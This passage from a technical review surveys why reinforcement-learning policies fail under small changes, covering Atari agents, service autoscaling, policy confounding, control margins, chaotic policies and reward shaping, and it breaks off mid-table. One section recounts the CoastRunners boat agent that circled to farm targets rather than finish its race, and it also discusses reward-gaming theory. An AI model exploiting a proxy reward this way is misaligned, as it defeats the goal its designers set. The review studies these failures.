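In more recent tests with HackAtari, some agents lost much less performance. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, trained five kinds of agent on 13 Atari games for 40 million frames, with five runs each, and tested them on altered versions of ten games. A pixel-based PPO agent lost only 7 per cent. The object-centred agents' results depended heavily on how the input described each object's position.

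Object-centred agents normally receive absolute coordinates, measured from a fixed point on the screen. In Asterix, a cauldron five pixels to the right of the player then produces different numbers on every platform, and the agent must learn the same response again for each. Derstroff and colleagues instead subtracted the player's position and velocity from those of every object. If the whole scene moves by an amount b, the relative position does not change:

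(object + b) − (player + b) = object − player.

The study combined both kinds of input with a simple network and with a transformer, a network that can process the objects as an unordered set. It also tested two changes that leave the game itself untouched. One moved the picture slightly by trimming the empty border, and the other listed the same objects in a different order. The losses were:

| Agent | Altered game | Picture moved | Objects reordered |
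|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with pixels | 7% | 88% | not applicable |
| Simple network, absolute positions | 62% | 44% | 85–93% |
| Simple network, relative positions | 7% | 5% | 85–93% |
| Transformer, absolute positions | 30% | 50% | about 0% |
| Transformer, relative positions | 4% | about 1% | about 0% |

The relative input stays the same when the picture moves, so the 1 and 5 per cent losses in that column are chance variation between test episodes. The outcome was less predictable in the altered games, where the same change of input reduced the simple network's loss from 62 per cent to 7. However, the designer has to choose a suitable reference object. In a game of tag, the transformer averaged 22.4 catches when positions were relative to the player, but only 1.4 when they were relative to a fixed landmark.

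Pixel-based PPO's 7 per cent appears to conflict with the earlier results, but the two studies used different variations and calculated the loss differently. Derstroff and colleagues define retained performance as

(score in altered game − lowest possible score) / (score in original game − lowest possible score).

For the 2025 Pong scores, where the lowest possible score is −21, the formula gives 6/39 (15 per cent) for PPO and 27/30 (90 per cent) for IMPALA. PPO's collapse in Pong would still count as a loss of 85 per cent, so the formula alone can't explain the difference. The averaging could explain part of it. Derstroff and colleagues report the interquartile mean, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the results. An agent that lost everything on two games out of ten and nothing on the other eight would show no loss. This method limits the effect of outliers, but it can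 also hide the collapses that matter most for safety.

Even if the 7 per cent is representative of altered games, the pixel-based agent lost 88 per cent of its performance when the picture moved, a change that would hardly affect a person. Using relative positions removes that weakness but does not rule out every shortcut. In Pong, for instance, the agent could still use them to locate the opponent's paddle.

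### Allocating computing resources

Large losses also occur outside games, but in practical tasks they can be harder to separate from other effects. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?*, tested agents that decide how many copies of an online service to run. Too few copies make the service slow or unreliable, and too many waste money. Every 15 simulated seconds, the agent receives six numbers, including processor use, the request rate and response times. It can then add or remove up to two copies, keeping the total between one and ten. The agent loses some reward for each copy and much more whenever the service violates its targets for speed and errors.

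All the agents trained for 50,000 steps on traffic that varied between 30 and 250 requests a minute. They then ran with frozen weights in hour-long simulations of this traffic pattern and five others. They were compared with a simple rule from Kubernetes, a widely used system for running such services. The rule multiplies the current number of copies of the service by processor use divided by 70 per cent, then rounds up. For example, three copies at 90 per cent use give 3 × 90/70, or 3.86, which rounds up to four copies.

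| Traffic | Rule: violations | PPO: violations | PPO: cost above rule | SAC: violations | SAC: cost above rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 41% | 0 | 64% |
| Periodic | 0 | 0 | 36% | 0 | 60% |
| Steadily rising | 0 | 0 | 18% | 0 | 30% |
| Variable (as in training) | 10.8 | 12.6 | 13% | 1.9 | 28% |
| Bursty | 30.0 | 13.7 | 24% | 8.1 | 48% |
| Flash (sudden threefold spike) | 15.0 | 19.1 | 43% | 18.9 | 86% |

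PPO had no violations on the three steadier traffic patterns, 13.7 on bursty traffic and 19.1 on flash traffic. However, it already had 12.6 on the kind of traffic it was trained on. The increase to 13.7 is far smaller than the variation between runs, and even the flash result varied by about 18 violations either way. DQN had fewer violations on bursty traffic than in its training conditions (17.4 against 31.2). Zhang and colleagues conclude that PPO generalised to the steadier patterns but failed to extrapolate to bursty and flash traffic, though much of this apparent failure may be due to the difficulty of fast-changing traffic or a short training budget.

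Flash traffic is still an interesting test because its request rate stays between 80 and 240 a minute, well inside the training range. It differs from the training traffic in how suddenly the rate changes. A check that only compared each current value with the training range would have found nothing unusual.

SAC had fewer violations than PPO on variable and bursty traffic, but it ran more copies, averaging 3.19 to 3.78 across the traffic patterns compared with 2.68 to 3.18 for PPO. Zhang and colleagues call the extra resources used to generalise better a transfer tax. On bursty traffic, SAC's policy cost about 19 per cent more than PPO's and had 41 per cent fewer violations. On flash traffic, it cost 30 per cent more and had no fewer violations. SAC also ran more copies when traffic was constant and neither agent had any violations, so it seems to have learned to keep spare capacity at all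 times rather than to recognise when it was needed.

The rule cost less than both agents on every traffic pattern. According to the paper's summary, it trailed the best learning agents on bursty and flash traffic, but the results support this only for bursty traffic. On flash traffic, the rule had both the fewest violations and the lowest cost. The violation counts call for some caution because another algorithm, DDPG, had as many as 989 in runs of only 240 decisions, and it is unclear what unit would allow more violations than decisions.

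Zhang and colleagues argue that the rule loses no performance when traffic changes because it never trained on any traffic. Although it cannot overfit, it can still suit the conditions poorly. On bursty traffic, it had 30.0 violations, barely fewer than the 33.4 of a controller that acted at random. The rule's 70 per cent target determines how much spare capacity it keeps, and the benchmark tested no other target. A lower target would cost more but might prevent some of those violations, so the results do not show whether SAC's advantage on bursty traffic came from learning or just from running more copies.

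## Why a policy that does well in training can fail after a small change

Many policies can earn the same return in training but behave differently in other conditions, which is known as underdetermination. In Pong, for example, an agent can follow either the ball or the opponent's paddle. Underdetermination explains how a fragile policy can get a perfect training score, but not why training would produce that policy when a more robust one scores just as well.

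### Habits that work only on the usual path

In Pong, the game itself links the paddle to the ball. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) describes cases in which the agent's own behaviour creates the misleading link. Its main example, the Frozen T-Maze, is a small grid with a green goal and a purple goal at the far end. The agent sees a green or purple signal only at the start and must walk to the goal of that colour. The reward is +1 for the correct goal, −1 for the wrong one and −0.1 for every step. The agent observes its position at every step and can remember past observations.

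In one maze task, a green or purple signal indicates which of two goals is correct. An agent that wanders at random has to remember the signal, because it can't infer the correct goal from its position. A trained agent takes one short route after a green signal and another after a purple one. If the routes don't overlap, the agent can infer the signal from its position alone, so its policy can ignore its memory and still earn the maximum return. In the test version, ice in the middle of the maze makes the agent slip between the upper and lower rows. An agent that saw a green signal then ends up on the purple route. If it still used the signal, it would walk to the green goal, but if it relies on position, it walks to the purple one and loses a point.

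Suau and colleagues call this policy confounding. Let Φ(s) be the part of the state that the policy uses, which here is the position. Policy π confounds Φ if, for some state and action,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a),

or if the same inequality holds for predictions of the next state. The left side is the reward to expect when the agent has reached Φ(s) by following π. The "do" on the right means that someone sets Φ(s) directly, so any history is possible. At the green goal, the left side is 1, because the trained agent only arrives there after a green signal. The right side can be 1 or −1, because an agent placed there could have received either signal.

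PPO's return on the icy maze rose, then fell once the agent had settled on its routes. To find out why, Suau and colleagues swapped the signal in the agent's memory, left everything else unchanged and measured how far the action probabilities moved. After 10,000 training steps, the swap strongly changed the probabilities near the end of the maze. By 100,000 steps, it had no effect. The network had learned to use the signal where it mattered and later stopped, probably because the agent no longer encountered any case in which the signal made a difference.

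This explanation implies that more varied experience should help, and it mostly did. DQN did well in both versions of the maze with a memory of 100,000 transitions, which still included exploration by its earlier policies. With a memory of 10,000, its test return fell as PPO's had, unless it kept taking random actions 10 per cent of the time. Replacing 20 per cent of PPO's actions with random ones also prevented the decline in the maze, but was not enough in a second task, where the agent must collect a key at one end of a corridor before opening a door at the other. In training, the agent always passed the key first, so being near the door meant that it had the key, but in the test it started near the door without the key.

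All of these environments are small grids, and Suau and colleagues leave open how common the problem is in realistic tasks. *Breaking Habits* (2025), a later paper, cites five studies as empirical evidence of the same phenomenon. Some describe agents that memorised action sequences in Atari games or relied on an on-screen timer. The five studies gave their own explanations for what they found, so they show that such habits occur in larger tasks but are weaker evidence about the cause.

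### Uncertainty left over from training

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) identifies a problem that practising on more routes would not remove. A finite set of training environments leaves many possibilities for how the unseen environments work, and the agent has to act without knowing which is true. This problem arises even when the agent observes the full state and the test situations come from the same distribution as the training ones.

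They express this as a partially observed Markov decision process, or POMDP, which is a decision process in which the agent cannot see the whole state. Let D be the evidence from training and P(M | D) the probability, given that evidence, that M is the true environment. In the epistemic POMDP, each episode starts by drawing one M from P(M | D). The agent acts in M until the episode ends and observes the ordinary state s, but never M itself. The complete state is the pair (M, s), and half of it is hidden. A policy's return in this process is

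J(π) = E[ J_M(π) ], with M drawn from P(M | D),

which equals its expected test return if the prior beliefs behind P are correct. The best policy for a partly hidden problem generally needs memory, and the best policy without memory may need to act at random. Standard training instead treats the problem as an ordinary Markov decision process, where a policy with neither is always good enough.

Ghosh and colleagues illustrated this problem with a guessing game. The agent sees a small picture of a garment from the FashionMNIST collection and must guess which of ten categories it belongs to. A wrong guess gives a reward of −1 and the agent tries again with the same picture, while a correct guess ends the episode. The picture determines the answer, so the task has no hidden information in the usual sense. They trained DQN on 10,000 pictures. On a new picture, it either guessed correctly at once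 or repeated the same wrong guess until the episode ended after 20 steps. Two variants that changed their guess after a mistake did better on new pictures, although all three performed equally well in training.

Suppose the training evidence makes a new picture 81 per cent likely to be a shirt, 9 per cent a pullover, 9 per cent a coat and 1 per cent a dress. If a policy without memory guesses category y with probability π(y), it makes 1/π(y) − 1 wrong guesses on average when y is correct. The expected number of wrong guesses is therefore

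Σ p(y) · (1/π(y) − 1),

which is smallest when π(y) is proportional to the square root of p(y). In this example, that means guessing "shirt" 56 per cent of the time. With no limit on the number of guesses, the strategies compare as follows:

| Strategy | Average wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Always "shirt" | Infinite (3.8 with a limit of 20) |
| All four equally often | 3 |
| In proportion to √p | 1.56 |
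| Most likely first, never repeating | 0.30 |

If the agent had only one guess, "shirt" would be the best choice, which is why the problem doesn't arise in ordinary image classification.

Adding randomness to every policy is not a general solution, because the right amount depends on how uncertain the agent should be. An agent that classifies images, for example, gains nothing by guessing randomly on an image it can already classify. Ghosh and colleagues prove that standard methods of keeping a policy random can therefore perform arbitrarily badly. They also show that the best action may be one that an agent would never choose if it knew its environment. Suppose there are two equally likely environments and two buttons. The first button earns 1 in one environment and loses 2 in the other, the second button does the reverse, and waiting earns 0. An agent that knew its environment would press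 the button that earns 1, but an agent with no memory loses 0.5 per press on average, so it should wait.

The practical method, LEEP, trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalises each for disagreeing with a combination of them all. With 200 training levels per game, its test return was higher than PPO's in three of four video games and about the same in the fourth. With only 50 levels of a maze game, PPO's test return fell during training to below that of its initial random policy, while LEEP avoided this decline. Some of LEEP's advantage may come from combining policies, since an ensemble without the penalty also beat PPO, though by less.

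The argument is weaker when a single policy is optimal in every environment that the evidence allows, because the agent then loses nothing by not knowing which one it is in. Even the best policy under the prior beliefs can still fail after a change to which those beliefs gave no weight, such as a mirrored camera.

### Optimal controllers with almost no margin

A policy can be fragile even if its designer knows the nominal system exactly and finds the true optimum. The best-known example comes from linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) control, a standard problem in control engineering. The system is linear, the cost is quadratic in the deviations and the control effort, and Gaussian noise affects both the movement and the sensors. Theory gives the exact optimal controller, which uses a Kalman filter to estimate the state from the noisy measurements, then multiplies the estimate by fixed gains to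 get the action.

An action can have more or less than its nominal effect, for example because a motor is slightly stronger than expected. If each action has m times its nominal effect, the gain margin is the range of m around 1 for which the system remains stable, meaning that deviations die out. An optimal controller that observes the full state has a guaranteed margin, which allows the effect of its actions to fall by half. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that no margin is guaranteed once the controller has to estimate the state.

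Doyle's counterexample has two state variables that both grow if left alone, and a sensor that measures only one of them. Let q be the weight on deviations in the cost, σ the strength of the random disturbances, f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ). The system can be stable only if

1 − (d + f − 4)/(2df) < m < 1 + 1/(df).

With q and σ both at 1,000, the system is stable only if m lies between about 0.972 and 1.0009, so a motor that pushes 0.1 per cent too hard makes it unstable. Raising q and σ further brings both limits arbitrarily close to 1. The filter predicts the effect of every action assuming that m is exactly 1. When m differs from 1, the filter's estimates are wrong, and high gains turn small errors into large corrections.

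Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, treated a version of this example as a reinforcement learning problem. The exact optimum was stable for m between 0.9802 and 1.0007. They searched for a policy with four adjustable numbers, using gradient ascent from 30,000 random starting points and building no knowledge of the system into the policy. The best policy they found scored 8.3 per cent worse than the optimum and was stable for m between 0.9633 and 1.0109. This range was wider, but an action 1.1 per cent stronger than nominal would still destabilise the system.

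They infer that model-free learning with incomplete observations can produce equally fragile policies, because LQG control is a special case of it. A policy trained on one robot might then fail on another of the same type because of manufacturing tolerances. The example shows that this can happen, but not that it is common. Its policy was also far simpler than a deep network, and the researchers calculated the gradients exactly, whereas a real learner would have to estimate them from experience.

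Training with stronger random disturbances narrows the margin in Doyle's example, because it raises σ. These disturbances push on the system from outside and don't change how it responds to the controller, as a wrong gain does. Venkataraman and Seiler instead multiplied the action during training by 1 + δ, where δ was drawn uniformly between −b and b. As they raised b from 0 to 0.4, the margins widened and the control cost increased, both in Doyle's example and in a simplified model of a flexible aircraft. The designer can therefore use b to choose how much performance to give up for robustness.

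Training on varied systems does not guarantee stability. Song, Slotine and Pham (2022), in *Example When Local Optimal Policies Contain Unstable Control*, point out that each system has its own boundary between stable and unstable control, while training maximises an average over systems. They compare a system in which x changes at the rate −x + u with one in which it changes at the rate −x + 20u. Under the policy u = kx, the first is stable for k below 1 and the second only for k below 0.05. At k = 0.5, x settles to zero in the first system but grows without limit in the second. If the second system is rare and episodes are short, a policy that destabilises it could still have the best average return.

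Something similar happened when they trained PPO over a range of dynamics to move a simulated peg until it touched a surface. The policy introduced oscillation and drift, which amounted to less than half a per cent in tests and would be easy to overlook. Song and colleagues say it is still not known how often such instability occurs in practice.

### Small disturbances that grow

Gain margins are difficult to calculate for a deep network controlling a walking robot, but researchers can measure sensitivity directly in a simulator. They start two copies in almost the same state, run the same policy in both and record how far apart they drift. The maximal Lyapunov exponent is the long-run rate of that drift,

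λ = (1/t) · ln( |s_t − ŝ_t| / |s_0 − ŝ_0| ),

for a very small initial difference and a large number of steps t. If λ is negative, the two copies converge. If it is positive, the difference grows exponentially, and the system is called chaotic if the states nevertheless remain within a limited region.

*Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Young and Pugeault, 2024) measured λ on seven simulated control tasks for SAC, TD3 (another model-free algorithm) and the model-based agent Dreamer V3. All three were chaotic on the four harder tasks, in which a two-legged walker stands, walks or runs and a cheetah-like robot runs. When the robots took no actions, λ was about zero, so the instability came from the policies. Dreamer's λ for walking was 0.161. At that rate, a difference of 0.0001 grows to 1 in about 57 steps of a 1,000-step episode. In an example with SAC, changing the walker's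 initial torso angle by 0.0005 degrees led to clearly different movements after about 50 steps and to large differences in total reward.

Chaotic movement does not always reduce the reward. On the cart-pole tasks, Dreamer's states diverged but its rewards did not, because it kept moving within a region where every state earned a high reward. On the walking and running tasks, the rewards diverged too, but all the agents still had high average returns, so the usual scores had not revealed the problem.

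These tests changed the state once and did not change the dynamics. A small change in friction would alter the state slightly at every step, so a chaotic policy would soon follow a different path. The exponent cannot be used to tell whether that path would earn less reward.

*GIFT* (2026) found the same sensitivity in SAC on a simulated humanoid and attributed it to training for reward alone. Its fine-tuning method cut λ by about a factor of ten for both SAC and PPO. Much of the instability was therefore avoidable and did not come from the task itself.

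### Whether model-free learning is to blame

A model-free policy contains no separate quantity for gravity or motor strength, so there is nothing to correct when these change. However, a model would not necessarily have prevented the failures. Doyle's controller is built from an exact model of the nominal system, yet it tolerates a smaller increase in gain than the policy that Venkataraman and Seiler found without one. Optimising for a single nominal system is enough to produce the fragility. The guessing game supports the same conclusion, since Ghosh and colleagues argue that any method would fail there if it treated its limited data as describing one fully observed process.

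A learned model can also learn the same misleading correlations as a policy. *Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) tested this in a small environment with a variable that accompanies the reward without causing it. Both plain SAC and a model-based version of SAC, which also trains on experience generated by its model, came to rely on that variable. The model-based version did worse under the most extreme shift because its model had learned that the variable produced reward, and the generated experience reinforced the mistake.

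Errors can then build up when an agent uses its model to look several steps ahead, since each prediction starts from the previous one. Park, Myung and colleagues (2026) argue in *VIGOR* that this makes model-based agents especially vulnerable to changes in camera images, because an unfamiliar background distorts the agent's internal description of the scene and the model carries that distortion through every predicted step. They say that in a model-free agent the distortion affects only a single-step prediction. That is true of the calculation, but a wrong action also leads to a new state from which the agent must act again, so errors can still accumulate as it acts, as they did in SAC's walker.

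Their scores do not show a clear advantage for either family. They trained agents on clean images and tested them with altered backgrounds, lighting and camera positions, among other changes. The mean returns for some of the agents were:

| Agent | Type | Six control tasks | Four robot-arm tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2 | Model-free | 626 | 41 |
| TD-MPC2 | Model-based | 599 | 40 |
| Dreamer V3 | Model-based | 635 | 64 |
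| SRM, designed for visual changes | Model-free | 752 | 92 |
| VIGOR, designed for visual changes | Model-based | 778 | 132 |

The three general-purpose agents performed similarly on the control tasks. The two agents designed for visual changes did much better, and one of them is model-free and the other model-based. VIGOR is built on TD-MPC2, so its gain of 179 points on the control tasks came from changing how a model-based agent trains. These returns were measured after the change, so they don't show how much each agent's performance dropped.

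The Lyapunov results also show that having a model did not guarantee stability. On the three simplest tasks, SAC and TD3 were stable, while Dreamer, which uses a model, was mildly chaotic. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Dreamer trained for one million steps and the others for five million.

### What a model could still add

Engineers can, however, express uncertainty in a model. In *Learning Robust Controllers via Probabilistic Model-Based Policy Search*, Charvet, Jensen and Murray-Smith (2021) used PILCO, an algorithm that learns a probabilistic model and improves its policy using the model's predictions. They set a minimum on the model's noise level to keep its predictions from becoming too certain. On a pendulum task without any disturbance, a minimum of 0.1 barely changed the median return (−163 against −166) but cut the standard deviation from 1,736 to 26. At the strongest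 disturbance they tested, the median improved from −538 to −420. The controllers without the minimum were also model-based, so the improvement came from the minimum.

Young and Pugeault used Dreamer's model in a similar way, predicting three possible futures from the same state and penalising the policy when these spread apart. This lowered λ on six of the seven tasks, but λ stayed positive on six.

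A model could help an agent more after the environment changes. Suppose an agent's model is the cart-pole formula and the pole's length is the only uncertain constant. The pole leans 0.05 radians, the agent pushes right, and the pole accelerates back at 6.9 radians per second squared instead of the 13.8 the model predicted. The agent can conclude that the length has doubled from 0.5 to 1.0 and calculate a new policy for the same goal.

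This example is unusually favourable because the formula is correct and only one constant is unknown. Dreamer's model is a neural network with no separate parameter for length, so correcting it would take more data and training. The agent must also collect that data before the pole falls, which leaves little time in a system as unstable as Doyle's.

Researchers have started to use models in this way for agents that learn from fixed recordings, which leave much of the environment uncertain. *Reflect-then-Plan* (2025) treats this problem as an epistemic POMDP and uses a learned model to plan at test time. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) also builds on the epistemic POMDP and relies on adaptation for generalisation. However, it notes that model-free agents with memory can handle partly hidden problems without learning to estimate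 explicitly what is hidden. Such an agent might respond correctly to a longer pole, but an engineer could not look up its estimate of the length or correct it by hand.

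## Reward shaping and whether it can make a policy robust

A fragile policy and a robust one can earn the same reward in the nominal environment, so changing the reward is a natural remedy to try. Reward shaping adds terms to the reward used in training. Engineers use it either to speed up learning, for example when the original reward arrives only at the end of a long task, or to change which behaviour earns the most, for example so that a robot moves gently rather than violently. Only the second kind of change alters the best policy, and with it how much disturbance that policy can tolerate.

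### Potential-based shaping

A bonus meant only to speed up learning can accidentally change which policy is best. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away, and it rode in circles around its starting point. In Klassen's simplified version, every move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and each forward move adds a bonus of 3. Moving forward and then back therefore gives a total of 2 − 1 = 1. Without discounting, an agent that repeats this forever collects more reward than one that reaches the goal.

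Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid such loops. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to every state, and adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Suppose Φ rises by 3 with every forward step of the bicycle and there is no discounting. Going forward still earns a bonus of 3, but going back now costs an extra 3, so the round trip totals −2, just as it would with no shaping.

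The same cancellation happens over a whole episode. For states s₀ to s_N, the shaping terms add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the next, and so on down the line, until only the two ends remain:

shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

If the task never ends, discounting shrinks the middle term to zero, provided Φ is bounded. If the task does end, the designer has to set Φ to zero in the final state. Either way,

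shaped return = original return − Φ(s₀).

The agent's actions cannot affect the state it starts in, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same.

The requirement that final states have zero potential is easy to overlook. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with zero potential, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the ending with no reward whenever γ exceeds about 0.1. Setting both potentials to zero makes the agent prefer the ending with a reward of 100. The requirement also applies to episodes that stop at a time limit, such as step 500 of the cart-pole task.

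Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) propose a shaping term for the cart-pole task based on the pole's tilt. Let Φ be minus the tilt in radians, with γ = 0.99. When the tilt grows from 0.04 to 0.05, the agent receives 0.99 × (−0.05) + 0.04, or about −0.01, long before the pole falls. If the pole then falls from a tilt of 0.2, the last step adds 0 + 0.2, which offsets earlier penalties and is not a net reward for falling.

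Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added term can make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the result by describing every reward change that preserves the best policies in a given task.

### The same optimum under any dynamics

The derivation makes no use of gravity, friction or any other part of the transition rule. It therefore holds in every context c that has the same starting states:

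shaped J(π, c) = J(π, c) − average of Φ(s₀).

In the earlier comparison at three equally weighted pole lengths, policy A had the better average return and policy B the better worst case. Shaping with an average starting potential of 20 would lower all their returns by 20, which would not change either ranking. Even training on all three lengths would favour the same policy with or without shaping.

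An agent that finds the exact optimum with potential-based shaping has therefore found an optimum of the original task, with the same weaknesses. Doyle's optimal controller, for example, would still have almost no stability margin. Shaping doesn't change the ranking of near-optimal policies either, because, as Klassen notes, it lowers the value of every policy at a state s by exactly Φ(s).

### How a potential might still help

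In practice, agents seldom find the exact optimum, so a potential can affect which policy they learn. It might guide exploration, give the network an easier function to learn, or favor one policy over another with almost the same return.

The evidence is strongest for shaping's effect on exploration, but it concerns learning rather than robustness. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial Q-values equal the potential. The potential is therefore an initial guess at the value of each state. Its effect depends on how it compares with the network's existing estimates, as *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) also notes for agents that explore by taking occasional random actions.

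Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, show that the effect of shaping can depend heavily on Q-learning's initial value estimates. On a 25-by-25 grid, they used each state's true optimal value as the potential, which should be ideal guidance. Q-learning converged quickly when its estimates started at 0, but failed to converge within 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or −1.

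Müller and Kudenko's analysis explains why the tilt potential would have little effect on the cart-pole task. Every step gives a reward of 1, so when value estimates are near 0, a step that makes the tilt worse still earns about 0.99 and looks like a success. They recommend adding a constant to Φ in all states except final ones. Here the constant would be 100, which subtracts 1 from the reward for every ordinary step, since 0.99 × 100 − 100 = −1. Steps that right the pole then earn about 0.01, and steps that tip it earn about −0.01. The final step earns about −99, even if the agent has balanced the pole all the way to the time limit. They warn that such a large penalty can make an agent avoid every final state, including the goal in tasks that have one.

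With ordinary hand-designed rewards, shaping can determine whether the agent learns the task at all. Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024), in *Position: Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL*, replaced the shaped rewards of three simulated robot tasks with sparse ones. The final score fell from 38,777 to 0 for a robot hand and from 7,554 to 5,237 for a humanoid. Shaping can therefore matter for robustness in the limited sense that an agent must learn a task before its performance can withstand changes. But effective shaping could also make a policy more fragile. In the maze with green and purple signals, the PPO agent became dependent on its position once it had settled on two short routes. A potential that led it to those routes sooner would leave it with less varied experience.

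Potential-based shaping might also help with function approximation. The network has to learn Q − Φ instead of Q, and if the potential Φ is close to the optimal value, mostly the differences between actions remain to be learned. The practical benefit may be small. Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, found that potential-based terms barely sped up learning on a humanoid robot. The terms tolerated rescaling far better than ordinary shaping terms, which makes them easier to tune, but this is robustness to the designer's choice of weights, not to changes in the environment such as a slippery floor.

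Shaping would affect robustness most directly by influencing which of several near-equal policies the agent learns, but a potential can only do this if the policies behave differently in training. In Pong, a designer might reward the agent for keeping its paddle level with the ball. As long as the opponent's paddle follows the ball, an agent that watches the opponent collects the same shaping rewards as one that watches the ball, so the potential gives neither policy an advantage.

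### Penalties that change the best policy

Shaping can widen a policy's safety margin if it is allowed to change which policy is optimal. Suppose a robot can reach its goal in 10 steps, 8 of them beside a ledge, or in 12 steps well away from it. The reward is −1 for each step and −100 for a fall. On the dry floor used in training, the robot never slips, so the route by the ledge is best. If the floor later becomes wet and the robot has a 1 per cent chance of falling at each step beside the ledge, the expected return of that route drops to about −17.7, while that of the longer route stays at −12.

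A penalty of w for every step beside the ledge makes the longer route best once 8w exceeds 2, so w must be more than 0.25. A penalty of this size has nearly the same effect as giving the agent a 0.25 per cent chance of falling at each of those steps. It stands in for a danger that never occurs in training, but it also makes the agent take two extra steps when the floor is dry.

Penalties on large actions work similarly. In Doyle's example, with strong disturbances (σ = 1,000), reducing the deviation weight from 1,000 to 10 raises the relative weight on control effort a hundredfold. The optimal controller then tolerates a motor about 0.5 per cent too strong, up from 0.09 per cent. But under the formula, this tolerance never exceeds about 0.74 per cent, however large the relative penalty on effort. The system is unstable without control, so the controller can reduce its effort only so far.

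A penalty can also be too large or aimed at the wrong danger. Suppose the longer route is blocked and an episode lasts 30 steps. The robot's total reward is −30 if it stands still and −10 − 8w if it walks past the ledge, so with w above 2.5 it never sets off. If the penalty is right for the ledge but the floor is slippery only on the longer route, the penalty steers the robot onto the slippery floor. Jeon and colleagues warn that badly tuned shaping can conflict with the intended behaviour and produce erratic movement.

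If the right weight for part of a reward is uncertain, it can be left adjustable. Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel (2026), in *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, record the parts of each reward separately, such as progress and control cost. The agent collects experience under the normal reward, but about half of its updates use rewards with the weights multiplied by factors from 0.25 to 4. The network receives the current weights as an input, so an operator can adjust its behaviour after training. Training this way also raised performance on the original reward by about 10 per cent across 23 control tasks. An operator who knew that the floor was wet could change the weights to make the policy more cautious, but the policy would not detect the water by itself.

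### The boat that never finished its race

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes a well-known case of an agent exploiting a badly chosen reward. In the game CoastRunners, people try to finish a boat race quickly, but the score comes from hitting targets along the route. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet the agent scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

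The game was the same in training and testing, so this was not a failure of robustness in the sense used here. Training on varied currents or boats might only have produced an agent that circled reliably in all of them. Potential-based shaping could not have helped either, because it would have left circling as the best policy. The reward itself needed to change, for example to one based on progress along the course.

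Adding a safety penalty carries a similar risk. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) calls a pair of rewards unhackable if increasing one never decreases the other. It proves that no such pair exists over the full range of policies unless one reward is constant or both rank all policies identically. If a penalty alters the ranking, some change of policy will therefore raise the penalised reward while lowering the original one. Limiting the policies the agent may choose from can avoid the problem, and Laidlaw (2025), in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, proposes keeping the agent close to a reference behaviour while it optimises a proxy reward.

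### Fitting a potential to resist wrong rewards

A paper from November 2026 uses potentials to protect training against errors in the reward. Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, start from a worst-case problem in which the uncertain part is the reward and not the dynamics:

max over π of min over r̃ in U of J(π, r̃).

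U is a set of rewards close to the one the designer wrote down. Many of its members differ only by a potential-based term and so rank all policies identically. For example, if an agent chooses once between two actions whose rewards can each be anything from 0 to 1, only the difference between the rewards affects its choice. An adversary still searches all possible pairs of rewards for the worst case, and noise in the adversary's estimates can make it drift between pairs that are equivalent for the agent.

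Liu and colleagues remove this redundancy by keeping one representative of each group of equivalent rewards. In their main experiments, a small neural network represents Φ. After each batch of experience, the algorithm adjusts Φ to minimise the size of the reward minus its shaping term, using the same measure of size that defines U. It then subtracts the fitted term from the rewards in the batch and makes an ordinary PPO update, with a bonus for keeping the policy random (the entropy version) or close to a reference policy (the KL version). For these two choices of U, maximising the reward plus the bonus is equivalent to solving the worst-case problem, so the algorithm needs no explicit adversary.

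With unaltered rewards, the method raised the mean return over eight tasks by 17.6 per cent in the entropy version and 39.0 per cent in the KL version. Tasks with large scores dominate those means, and averaging the eight percentage gains instead gives about 18 and 34 per cent. The researchers then corrupted the training reward on four walking and running tasks. Whenever the reward was zero or negative, they added a random amount averaging 3, so a policy could receive positive reward for moving backwards. The table gives returns for the entropy version, all scored with the original reward.

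| Task | Unaltered: no potential | Unaltered: fitted | Corrupted: no potential | Corrupted: random potential | Corrupted: fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,905 | 3,215 | 1,187 | 1,252 | 2,288 |
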